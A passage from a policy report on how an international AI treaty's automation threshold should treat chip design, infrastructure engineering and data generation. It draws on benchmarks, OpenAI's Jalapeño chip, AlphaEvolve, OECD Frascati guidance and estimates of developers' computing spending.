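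Their next version did better at this. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes giving the agent less than a page of instructions, some existing software and a Google paper on compressing the memory that a language model uses while it generates text. In 80 hours the agent chose an architecture for an accelerator, wrote and tested the code, and laid out the design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The agent also designed a network switch feature that speeds up the training of large models across many chips. The paper reports that the main bottleneck is now the time people need to review the agent's work.

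Verkor chose which designs to present, and independent benchmarks give lower figures. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had four agents make 9,136 attempts to build hardware for running small language models or to speed up hardware that already worked. The best two, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the success rates on the two tasks, so an agent that succeeded half the time at each would score 25. Most failures involved stored data, where an error may not affect the output until several steps later. The researchers retested 69 passing designs under new conditions, and 45 failed. More than a third of the attempts to speed up a correct design broke it or produced no design.

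Results are similar when the agents must produce a physical layout. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports that 25.0% of the digital circuits and 35.2% of the analogue ones met the requirements, over 396 runs by six agents. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which covers 353 layout tasks, found that models were much better at understanding the concepts than at using the tools. At these rates, agents are useful to an engineer who can check ten attempts and keep the best, though a company could not leave them to design a chip unsupervised. Suppliers are already selling on that basis. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of chip-design software, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

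People still do more of the architecture work than of the later steps. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a processor project in which a human set the goals, suggested the main architectural directions (such as carrying out several instructions at once), and decided when to stop. LLM agents did the detailed design, coding and verification.

None of these benchmarks covers fabrication processes or manufacturing equipment, so there is no comparable success rate for either. Factories have long used machine learning to spot defects and adjust machines, but that is very different from inventing a new process. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives reasons to expect this research to lag behind software. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and never becomes training data, the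 tasks are varied, and somebody has to run physical experiments.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The strongest commercial case so far is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that its own models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) added that AI had helped engineers explore possible designs, shorten the verification cycle and improve the arithmetic circuits. On three public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems OpenAI chose for comparison.

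In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) think the chip is as good as OpenAI says. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They would rather compare the chip with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, and on those figures it still produces more output per megawatt. They count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, whereas OpenAI counts nine months from the initial design.

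It is less clear how much AI contributed to this. The most specific figures, which Shan and colleagues relay from OpenAI, are that AI assistance shrank one type of calculating unit by 8% and another by 10%. Those savings are worthwhile on an expensive chip, but they can't explain most of an efficiency gain of 50% to 90%. Shan and colleagues credit much of the performance to the team designing the hardware and software together. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* also found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. Jalapeño is therefore good evidence that AI can shorten a leading chip project, but not that AI can run one.

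### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research done by companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which includes all four activities above. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so that there are more chips as well as better ones.

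| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, many more to make the chips | About 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10^5 times |

The percentages are for each loop working alone after full automation. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could easily slow down instead. For hardware, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar.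 Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller return when AI does only the cognitive work, but probably still more than one doubling. The chance of acceleration is about 75% with software and chip technology combined, and about 90% with all three loops.

All these odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they come from a companion paper that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The ranking of the delays is more secure than the percentages. From it, Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first and to have the greatest potential for a sudden jump. Growth that depended on chips would start more gradually but would be more likely to accelerate eventually. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a mathematical reason why delay matters, which is that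 growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time taken to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Delays also differ within the chip technology loop. A factory can start making a new design within weeks if it suits the existing process, whereas ASML has to build an improved machine and a chipmaker has to install it before it can be used. Even a new design takes time to make up a large share of existing chips. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that factories need roughly a year to make as many chips as already exist.

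Jalapeño's schedule is a little slower than that. Tape-out was in November 2025, and OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 13 months later. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase over 2027, with most of the chips arriving towards the end of that year. An AI that designed the chip in an afternoon would have saved only the months before tape-out. In the two years between tape-out and the arrival of most of the chips, a developer that trained a new model every three months could complete the software loop eight times.

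FPGAs are an exception, because engineers can load a new design onto one without a factory, but the design runs more slowly. In AIChipBench, the reference design for the smallest full language model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, produces four tokens (word fragments) a second, so avoiding the factory this way is of little use for frontier AI.

### Should the threshold count chip work?

The main argument for including chip design and manufacture is that a better chip increases effective compute just as a better algorithm does. This is especially relevant to a developer that has money but not enough electricity. Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI as limited by data-centre power, so a chip that does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt lets it run proportionally more copies of a model, including copies that do research. A threshold that ignored chips would also miss the case in which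 software progress stalls and hardware drives progress instead, which Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible.

Another reason for MIRI's treaty drafters to restrict chip research is that efficient chips would make data centres easier to hide. Scher and colleagues would search for hidden chips partly by monitoring power consumption. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If a new chip did four times as much work per watt, the same computing power would need less than 2 megawatts, a load much easier to disguise as that of an ordinary industrial site. This is a sound reason for a ban to cover chip research, but a weaker one for counting chip research towards an automation threshold, since a chip designed by people would make a data centre just as easy to hide.

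One argument for excluding chip design and manufacture is that new chips take time to deploy. Rivals want early warning of full automation because the software loop might leave them little time to respond, but a chip that takes a year to reach its first data centre gives them that time anyway. Chip factories are also large, few and hard to hide. A design team's work is no easier to observe than an AI laboratory's, but its chips must be made in one of those factories before they can add to anyone's computing power.

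Separate rules can cover chip manufacture. The MIRI draft would require tracking of new chips through the concentrated supply chain and export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. Such rules limit the quantity of computing power regardless of whether people or machines designed the chips, so a state can enforce them without deciding how much of the design AI did. They do not stop a country from improving chips in its own factories. To prevent that, a treaty would need something like MIRI's research restrictions, or inspectors in the factories.

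Including chip design and manufacture would also widen the negotiations. Davidson and colleagues list Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as places that a chip-driven acceleration would probably involve. A threshold agreed between the United States and China could then depend on the work of engineers in countries that had not signed the agreement.

Under a share trigger, including chip work would delay the threshold for as long as engineers still do much of that work themselves. Under an activity trigger, a list that said only "chip design" would let a state argue that Verkor had crossed the threshold in March 2026 with a processor as powerful as one from 2011. A usable entry would have to specify AI chips, and probably a level of performance close to the best on the market.

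### Applying the four tests

The table assumes that the threshold does not already name chip companies, and that its actor test covers the leading AI developers.

| Activity | List test | Purpose test | Effect test | Actor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor architecture | If "AI chip design" is listed | Yes, for AI chips | Yes, for large gains | Only for developers' own chips |
| Layout and verification | Probably, under the same entry | Yes, for AI chips | Doubtful, as most gains are small | Only for developers' own chips |
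| Fabrication processes | Only if listed separately | Rarely | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Manufacturing equipment | Only if listed separately | Rarely | Yes, usually after years | No |

The purpose test separates the activities fairly well. OpenAI has stated publicly that better infrastructure leads to "more capable AI models", so a rival could establish the aim of Jalapeño from public sources. TSMC's processes and ASML's machines also serve makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers, so either company could truthfully say it was improving its technology for those customers. Nvidia is a harder case because it could say that the purpose of a new AI chip is to sell chips.

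The effect test gives nearly the reverse result. It covers the equipment makers, whose work takes the longest to have an effect, but might leave out an AI that improved chip layouts by a few per cent at a time. The actor test treats identical work differently depending on the employer. It would count the work of OpenAI's engineers on Jalapeño but not that of Broadcom's, so OpenAI could take work out of scope by giving Broadcom a larger share of the next chip.

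A list of covered activities gives drafters the most control. Drafters mainly worried about a fast software loop could leave fabrication and equipment to export controls and factory inspections, and require developers to report AI's part in designing AI chips without counting it towards the threshold. They would need to revisit that choice if the delay after tape-out shrank from years to a few months.

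## Infrastructure engineering and ordinary software development

Infrastructure engineering means building and maintaining the systems on which developers train and run their models. An engineer can sometimes get more work out of existing chips within days by changing the software that runs on them, while a new chip takes about a year to reach a data centre. That delay is a reason to leave chip factories out of scope, but it does not apply to infrastructure engineering, which is part of the fast software loop. Infrastructure engineering is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because it uses many of the same skills and tools as programming at any large software company.

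### Between an experiment and its result

Suppose a researcher wants to train a test model on 512 chips. A scheduler finds machines with enough free capacity and starts the job. A training framework divides the model and its data among the chips and combines their results after each step. A compiler translates the researcher's code into instructions for the particular chip and sets the order of the calculations and when to fetch data from memory. Most of the arithmetic happens in kernels, low-level routines that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as fast as the chip allows.

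Large training runs often break down, so engineers also write recovery software. This software regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model (a checkpoint), detects failed machines, replaces them and restarts the run from the last checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes such a system on runs with 9,600 Nvidia chips. ByteDance compared it with an older method that relied on performance alerts and a timeout of about 30 minutes. On a run of that size, a stall that only the timeout caught would have wasted about 4,800 chip-hours. Smaller clusters also need this kind of work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers training on 504 chips, analyses the warning signs of failure, slow checkpoint storage, the exclusion of faulty machines and chains of automatic retries.

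Much of this looks like the maintenance that a clause modelled on nuclear safeguards would exclude. ByteDance's experience suggests the exclusion would be hard to apply. Some failures in its runs began when engineers first deployed a feature for training on longer texts, which caused several faults in the code. Fixing those faults was maintenance, but it was also part of giving the model a new ability.

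A faster kernel allows more experiments on the same chips. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips for experiments, or 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Each experiment takes 10,000 chip-hours, so the developer can run 72 a month. One kernel accounts for 40% of the running time, and an engineer makes it 1.25 times as fast. The kernel's part of each experiment falls from 4,000 chip-hours to 3,200, the whole experiment takes 9,200, and the developer can run 78 a month. In general, if a kernel takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the number of experiments grows by a factor of

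1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The factor here is about 1.087, so the engineer's change has the same effect as adding 87 chips. Even an infinitely fast kernel would allow only 120 experiments a month, because the other 60% of the program's work would take as long as before.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented case of AI doing this work is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. A person marks the parts of a program that the system may change and supplies a working first version, however crude. The person also writes an evaluator, a separate program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

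The system then repeats a cycle. It picks a program from its database, along with some other good ones as examples, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes changes to particular lines. The system applies the changes, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its score. It can run easy tests first to discard bad programs before they use much computing power. The database favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety, because a search that built only on the current best program could get stuck. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Results were clearly worse when the researchers turned off the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time.

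AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out tasks that depend on manual experiments. Infrastructure engineering suits it well because speed is easy to measure and a program can check whether faster code still gives the right answers.

Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing systems, including the scheduler that assigns jobs with different needs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a new formula, a few lines long, for ranking the available machines. The researchers scored candidates in a simulator based on past workloads and tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The formula has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources since the company adopted it. Google can use that capacity for AI training or for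 anything else it runs.

The second target was a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. It divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one human experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel had therefore taken up about 5% of the training time. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed.

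AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster. Attention is the central operation of a transformer, and this kernel belonged to a finished model that Google runs at large scale. In a fourth, more modest result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs, and the chip's designers accepted the change. Google's ordinary design software found the same improvement independently at a later stage, so the case is weak evidence that AI can improve chips in ways that older tools cannot.

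The kernel result shows that drafters using the effect test would have to specify where to measure the effect. If a treaty counted only improvements of at least 5%, AlphaEvolve's change would qualify based on the kernel's speed but not on the length of the training run. Measuring the whole run is better because its length determines how soon the next model arrives, but most infrastructure improvements are small at that level.

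### One system in every disputed field

Novikov and colleagues used the same cycle for pure mathematics. They tried it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

By 2026 AlphaEvolve had many more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. It also reduced the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and in two days it found better rules for cache memory, where an earlier human effort had taken months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the haulage company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%. Google's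 scientists used it to reduce errors in DNA sequencing. The post also mentions synthetic data and safety measures for frontier models. Within about a year, one system had been used for all the activities whose place in the scope is disputed: chip design, infrastructure, ordinary software, data generation, safety and science in other fields.

Google made the system available to all its cloud customers in July, according to Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026). Early users included the chemical company BASF and JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the database and the software that writes the prompts, while the customer supplies the evaluator, which determines what the search is for. *Adapting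 AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. This is the same kind of engineering as the work on the Gemini kernel, on the same family of chips, but its aim is privacy.

Meta has a similar system, KernelEvolve, whose agents write kernels for the models that choose and rank content for Meta's users. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports correct code for all 480 combinations of operation and chip in its tests, speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on real workloads, and a cut in development time from weeks to hours. There are also free versions of such systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

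This matters most for the stricter kind of activity trigger, which a state sets off as soon as it has a system that can automate a listed activity. If the list included "kernel optimisation" without further detail, a rival could argue that Google crossed the threshold in 2025 and that anyone who has downloaded the free programs since then has crossed it too. A rule that banned or counted the system itself would also cover its use on the haulage company's routes. A threshold for infrastructure engineering therefore has to depend on what a developer uses AI to do.

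### From a training kernel to a shop's website

The table lists types of software work, starting with the work closest to model training. We assume that the list includes "software that runs the training of general-purpose models" and that the actor test covers the leading AI developers.

| Work | List test | Purpose test | Effect test | Actor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster kernel for training Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes for the kernel, doubtful for the whole run | Yes |
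| A faster routine in a shared open-source library | Probably | Depends on the contributor | Yes, if training uses the routine | Only if the contributor works for a developer |
| A more efficient database | No | No | Usually slight | Only for a developer's own staff |
| A coding product | No | In part | Possibly large | Only for a developer's own product |
| A shop's website | No | No | No | No |

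The purpose and actor tests start to cause problems when applied to shared software libraries. Google trains Gemini with JAX, an open-source library for numerical computing that scientists also use. Suppose a university physicist speeds up a JAX routine to simulate airflow over a wing. If Gemini's training code calls that routine, the next Gemini will train faster, even though the physicist doesn't work for an AI developer and didn't intend to help one. The same change from a Google engineer on the Gemini team would meet all four tests. Because the improvement is free to everyone, a state that counted it against a rival would probably have benefited from it too.

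The list and purpose tests both exclude the work on the Spanner database. Spanner stores data for many Google services, and writing less of it to disk saves money, but storage seldom limits model training. Only the actor test still counts the change as AI research, because Google employs the engineers.

The effect on AI progress falls with distance from the model but rises again at the coding product, so drafters can't simply pick a point along the chain and exclude everything beyond it. A coding agent isn't part of the training computation, but the developer's own researchers use it to write their experiments. Suppose they spend half their time on code and a new version of the agent makes that half go twice as fast. By the same formula as for kernels, the same staff can finish a third more projects, provided that they have enough chips to run them. That would be far more than the 1% gain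 from the Gemini kernel. The agent also has a mixed purpose, since the company sells it to outside programmers.

The shop's website meets none of the tests, but the programmer who builds it may use the same coding agent as the AI researcher. The tests can distinguish the programmer's work from the researcher's, but not the tools they use.

### What researchers spend their time on

The case for counting engineering depends on how much of AI research it makes up. In *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked eight researchers and engineers about their work. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, although the senior ones did less of this work because they managed other people. Most thought choosing the right idea mattered a great deal, but their descriptions suggested that it took little dedicated time. One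 said a fairly complex method would probably need five rounds of debugging.

Infrastructure work grew with the size of the experiments. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while two who worked on large ones described it as a considerable burden. One of the eight pointed out that research papers leave out most of this work on large clusters, so a rival government that estimated a developer's activities from its publications would underestimate the engineering.

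All eight researchers Owen interviewed expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Two thought that agents would soon carry out whole experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their work. Owen was less sure about performance engineering (making an existing system faster or more efficient), because existing AI's progress on it was unclear and the researchers disagreed about whether AI would be reliable enough and reason well enough. Google had already automated part of this work before Owen's interviews appeared, so a company can evidently automate infrastructure work well before outsiders hear of it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the scheduling formula had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

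Eight interviews from 2024 are a small and dated sample, but later evidence is consistent with them. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers and reports that the top companies increasingly prioritize making their models better at programming and AI research. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, a separate interview study published by Forethought, cites a 2024 statement by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for 2026, as well as a 2025 survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools every day.

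These numbers are good evidence that AI has taken over much of programming, but weaker evidence about AI research. The Google figure covers new code across the whole company, and the survey covers programmers in general. A state that used either to measure the automation of AI research would in effect be adopting the broadest definition of AI research, one that includes ordinary software development.

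A finer list of tasks helps with this. O\*NET, the American government's occupational database, lists the first task of computer researchers as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which fits nearly every programmer. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 narrower tasks in six categories and rates how far AI has automated each on a scale from 0 to 5. It splits a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. Treaty drafters could use the same rule, because a single entry for "engineering" would hide the difference between writing code, which AI now does well, and deciding how to share out a computing cluster.

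Epoch AI's category for running models covers monitoring training runs, maintaining clusters and keeping inference reliable. Reliable inference means that a finished model stays available to customers, and the work is much like what any internet company does for its own service. IFP's pacing proposal would have developers move staff towards this work once they pass a threshold. Including it does no harm in Epoch AI's list, which is meant to track automation, but a threshold that copied the whole list would discourage the shift IFP wants.

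### The Frascati rule

Statisticians have long had to separate research from ordinary programming, because governments count spending on research and often give tax relief for it. Their standard guide is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under it, a software project is research and development only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and its aim is to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether customers will buy the product does not count.

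The manual's examples of research include new operating systems, new programming languages and more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. Its examples of work that doesn't count include business software made with known methods, websites made with existing tools and routine debugging of existing systems. Debugging does count if it is done before experimental development ends.

In the chain above, the rule excludes the shop's website and most work on a coding product's menus and payment pages. It would admit a new kind of kernel, but also a new method of storing or encrypting data, because it separates research from routine work in any field without distinguishing AI from other fields. It could therefore only narrow a scope that another test had already limited to AI.

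A second part of the guidance fits infrastructure better. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual since published as complementary guidance, counts routine software work as research only if it is a necessary part of a research project. If the work also serves other purposes, only the research part counts. Under this approach, restarting a failed experimental training run would count even though the restart is routine, but keeping a chatbot online for customers would not. A scheduler used for both would count in proportion to its research use.

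The requirement of uncertainty is harder to apply once AI does the work. The draft annex warns that growing automation could make the steps of machine-learning development routine, which would cast doubt on whether to record them as research. For example, the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve found in 2025 qualified under the manual, which includes more efficient algorithms found with new techniques. A customer who orders a similar search from Google's cloud today is using an existing tool, and could argue that the work is routine.

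Excluding routine work would somewhat reduce the total in a survey of research spending. In a share trigger, it would make a developer appear further from the threshold as AI took over more work completely. Suppose a developer does 500 units of engineering, and AI does all of 300 units and half of the other 200. The share is 400 / 500, or 80%. If the 300 fully automated units are classed as "routine" and leave the scope, the share falls to 100 / 200, or 50%.

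The rule also relies on companies to sort their own work. Under British tax guidance, which the draft summarises, the test is whether a competent professional could readily deduce how to make the parts of a system work together. Two governments could disagree about the answer for any kernel, especially when the professional has an AI agent to help. Some companies refuse to sort the work. Amazon told the American financial regulator that it develops new products and maintains old ones at the same time, and that any line between research and other costs "would be imprecise".

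Of the two parts, only the rule about necessary work is worth adopting. A treaty could count routine engineering when a covered research project needs it, and drop the requirement that the engineering itself be novel or uncertain.

### Counting engineering inside an AI developer

One argument for including engineering is that it is the largest part of AI research that AI can readily take over. A scope limited to choosing ideas and interpreting results would omit most of the hours that Owen's researchers described. It would also miss the early stages of automation, because AI is taking over coding first. Under this scope, rivals' measure of a developer's automation would barely change even if agents wrote every experiment, tuned every kernel and ran the cluster.

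One of Owen's researchers doubted that automating coding would speed up research much. The researcher argued that in novel work, writing the code yourself is how you notice the decisions you are making and later find out what went wrong. This is a reason to expect a smaller speedup than one would estimate from the hours spent coding. It is a weaker reason to exclude coding from a threshold based on the share of work automated, because the code is part of the research whether or not automating it saves time.

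The case against including engineering is that every software firm does it. Banks, retailers and trucking companies also write code, schedule jobs and recover from crashed machines, and many now buy AI agents to help. An activity trigger that listed "software engineering" would cover all of these companies. Even "machine-learning infrastructure" would cover Klarna and Meta's recommendation systems.

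Both arguments are right about the facts, but the first concerns work inside an AI developer, while the second concerns a type of skill found throughout the economy. A threshold can include engineering without including every software firm if it classifies work by the project it supports. It would cover the code, kernels and cluster operations that a developer uses for experiments and training runs on general-purpose models. Schedulers already record which job each chip is running, so an inspector with access to those records could check much of the division between research and serving customers, though a rival relying on satellites and published papers could not.

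Such a scope would leave out coding products, which may speed up research more than any kernel does. Under a share trigger, this omission matters less than it seems, because AI's share of the covered engineering rises when a developer's researchers hand their experiments to a coding agent. The threshold therefore reflects the product's use in AI research without counting the work of building it. Under an activity trigger, the entry would have to require that AI run all of a frontier developer's training infrastructure, because AI had already automated some individual tasks within it by 2025.

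## Data generation

Data generation means producing the text, tasks and feedback that a model learns from. A scheduler's records can separate most research jobs from customer service, but data generation is harder to separate because a developer often makes data by running an existing model, which is also how it serves customers.

### Kinds of data work

Current model development uses five main kinds of data work:

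- **Synthetic text.** A model writes explanations, rewrites web pages or works through problems, and the developer adds the results to its training text.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the first learns to imitate the second. The model it imitates may be the developer's own or a competitor's.
- **Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. A grader is a program that assigns the reward, for instance by running tests on the model's code.
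- **Human labelling.** People write example answers, choose the better of two answers or mark mistakes.
- **Logs of product use.** Developers collect conversations with customers, along with signs of whether the customer accepted the answer.

These kinds overlap. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls training material synthetic if an automated process produced it, wherever the original question came from. If a model solves a real exam question and the developer trains it on the solution, the solution is synthetic data. Under this definition, an entry for "synthetic data" in a list test would cover much of reinforcement learning, but a developer could reasonably read it as covering only text that a model wrote in advance.

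### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model's programming. The figures below are invented.

1. The developer picks a few hundred seed tasks of suitable difficulty.
2. A model writes new versions of them, mostly harder, each with tests that a correct solution must pass.
3. A program checks the new tasks and discards those that are faulty or too easy, which leaves 10,000.
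4. The model in training attempts each task 16 times, making 160,000 attempts.
5. The grader runs the tests, and a quarter of the attempts pass.
6. The developer trains the model on the 40,000 successes. Many methods also use the failures, to make similar attempts less likely.
7. The improved model starts again at step 4. It learns nothing from tasks it always solves, so the developer returns to step 2 for harder ones.

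*SynthRL* (2025) describes an automated version of the first three steps for questions about images. It selects seed questions by difficulty, writes harder variants, and checks that the answers are right and that the variants are harder.

Most of the computation in this example is inference. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and about six to train on one. If each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, the model produces 800 million tokens and trains on 200 million of them. Producing the tokens takes 1,600 million operations per parameter and training takes 1,200 million, so inference accounts for 57% of the total even before counting the writing of the tasks. Chips usually work less efficiently during inference than during training. At half the efficiency, inference would take up 73% of the chip time.

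The loop can also teach a model to do AI research. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) starts from 60 seed tasks in machine-learning engineering and uses AI agents to turn them into a large and varied collection. Such tasks are normally slow to attempt because the agent has to train a small model each time. The new tasks have much smaller datasets, which cut the average running time from 196 seconds to 14. A threshold that excluded this work would miss one way that AI systems help train later systems to do AI research.

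People still help decide what counts as success. *EvoSyn* (2025) calls reliable checks a central bottleneck, because the models that write tasks also make things up, and it automates the search for better ways to filter those tasks. Without good checks, training on generated data can make models worse. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* notes that models trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate, especially when synthetic data replaces real data, and that mixing in real data each time helps. A developer might therefore automate nearly all data work by volume while a few people keep control of the graders.

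### How much developers spend on it

No developer publishes a figure for data generation alone. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending on computing power, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. About $5 billion went to research and development, including training, and $1.8 billion to inference for customers. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years.

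*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A final training run is the one that produces the released model.

| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
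| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, and Denain and Wu do not divide it further. The last column also includes some data generation, because they count reinforcement learning, during which the model produces its own attempts, as part of the final runs. The table covers only computing, so it excludes wages for human labellers.

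The sums could still be large. If synthetic data took only a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing outside its final runs, it would have cost about $450 million in 2024, nearly as much as the final runs. Budgets have since grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This implies about $8 billion for R&D computing in 2025. The update gives no separate figure for data either.

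### Why it looks like serving customers

As with experiments, a rival watching from outside can't tell whether a data centre is serving customers or generating training data. Someone with access to the logs could distinguish the two more easily. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares serving customers with generating training attempts. A service has to respond to requests as users send them and can only partly predict what will come next. In reinforcement learning, the developer knows the whole batch of tasks beforehand, uses the same tasks repeatedly, and mainly wants the batch to finish soon. The model also changes during training. These differences help less with synthetic text, since an unchanging model generating a million documents overnight for training looks much like one filling a bulk order for a business customer.

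The MIRI draft treaty relies on a different distinction, between inference and training. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so inspectors could restrict training by limiting the connections between chips. In an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to anything else. The slow links could carry text in and out, but not gradients, the corrections that chips share during training. Such a limit would hardly affect data generation, because its output is mostly text. A trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

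This gap is tolerable in a ban on large training runs, because a developer gains little from data it is not allowed to train on. The MIRI draft also counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training, and its definitions include data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", although its article on restricted research does not mention it. Under the draft, training runs above 10^22 operations may use only approved methods. But an automation threshold depends on who or what did the work, and a monitor that finds no training under way still does not know whether AI has taken over the data work.

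Scher and colleagues concede that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They were not very worried about this in August 2025, because AIs did not obviously seem capable enough then for their inference to matter much. That reason is weaker now that AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work.

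Distillation makes the problem worse, because the inference may happen in a competitor's data centre. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax was generating data, but to Anthropic this was inference for an outside user. A Chinese inspector in Anthropic's data centre would have had no reason to class the exchanges as AI research, and an American inspector in MiniMax's would not have seen the inference.

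### Telling the two apart

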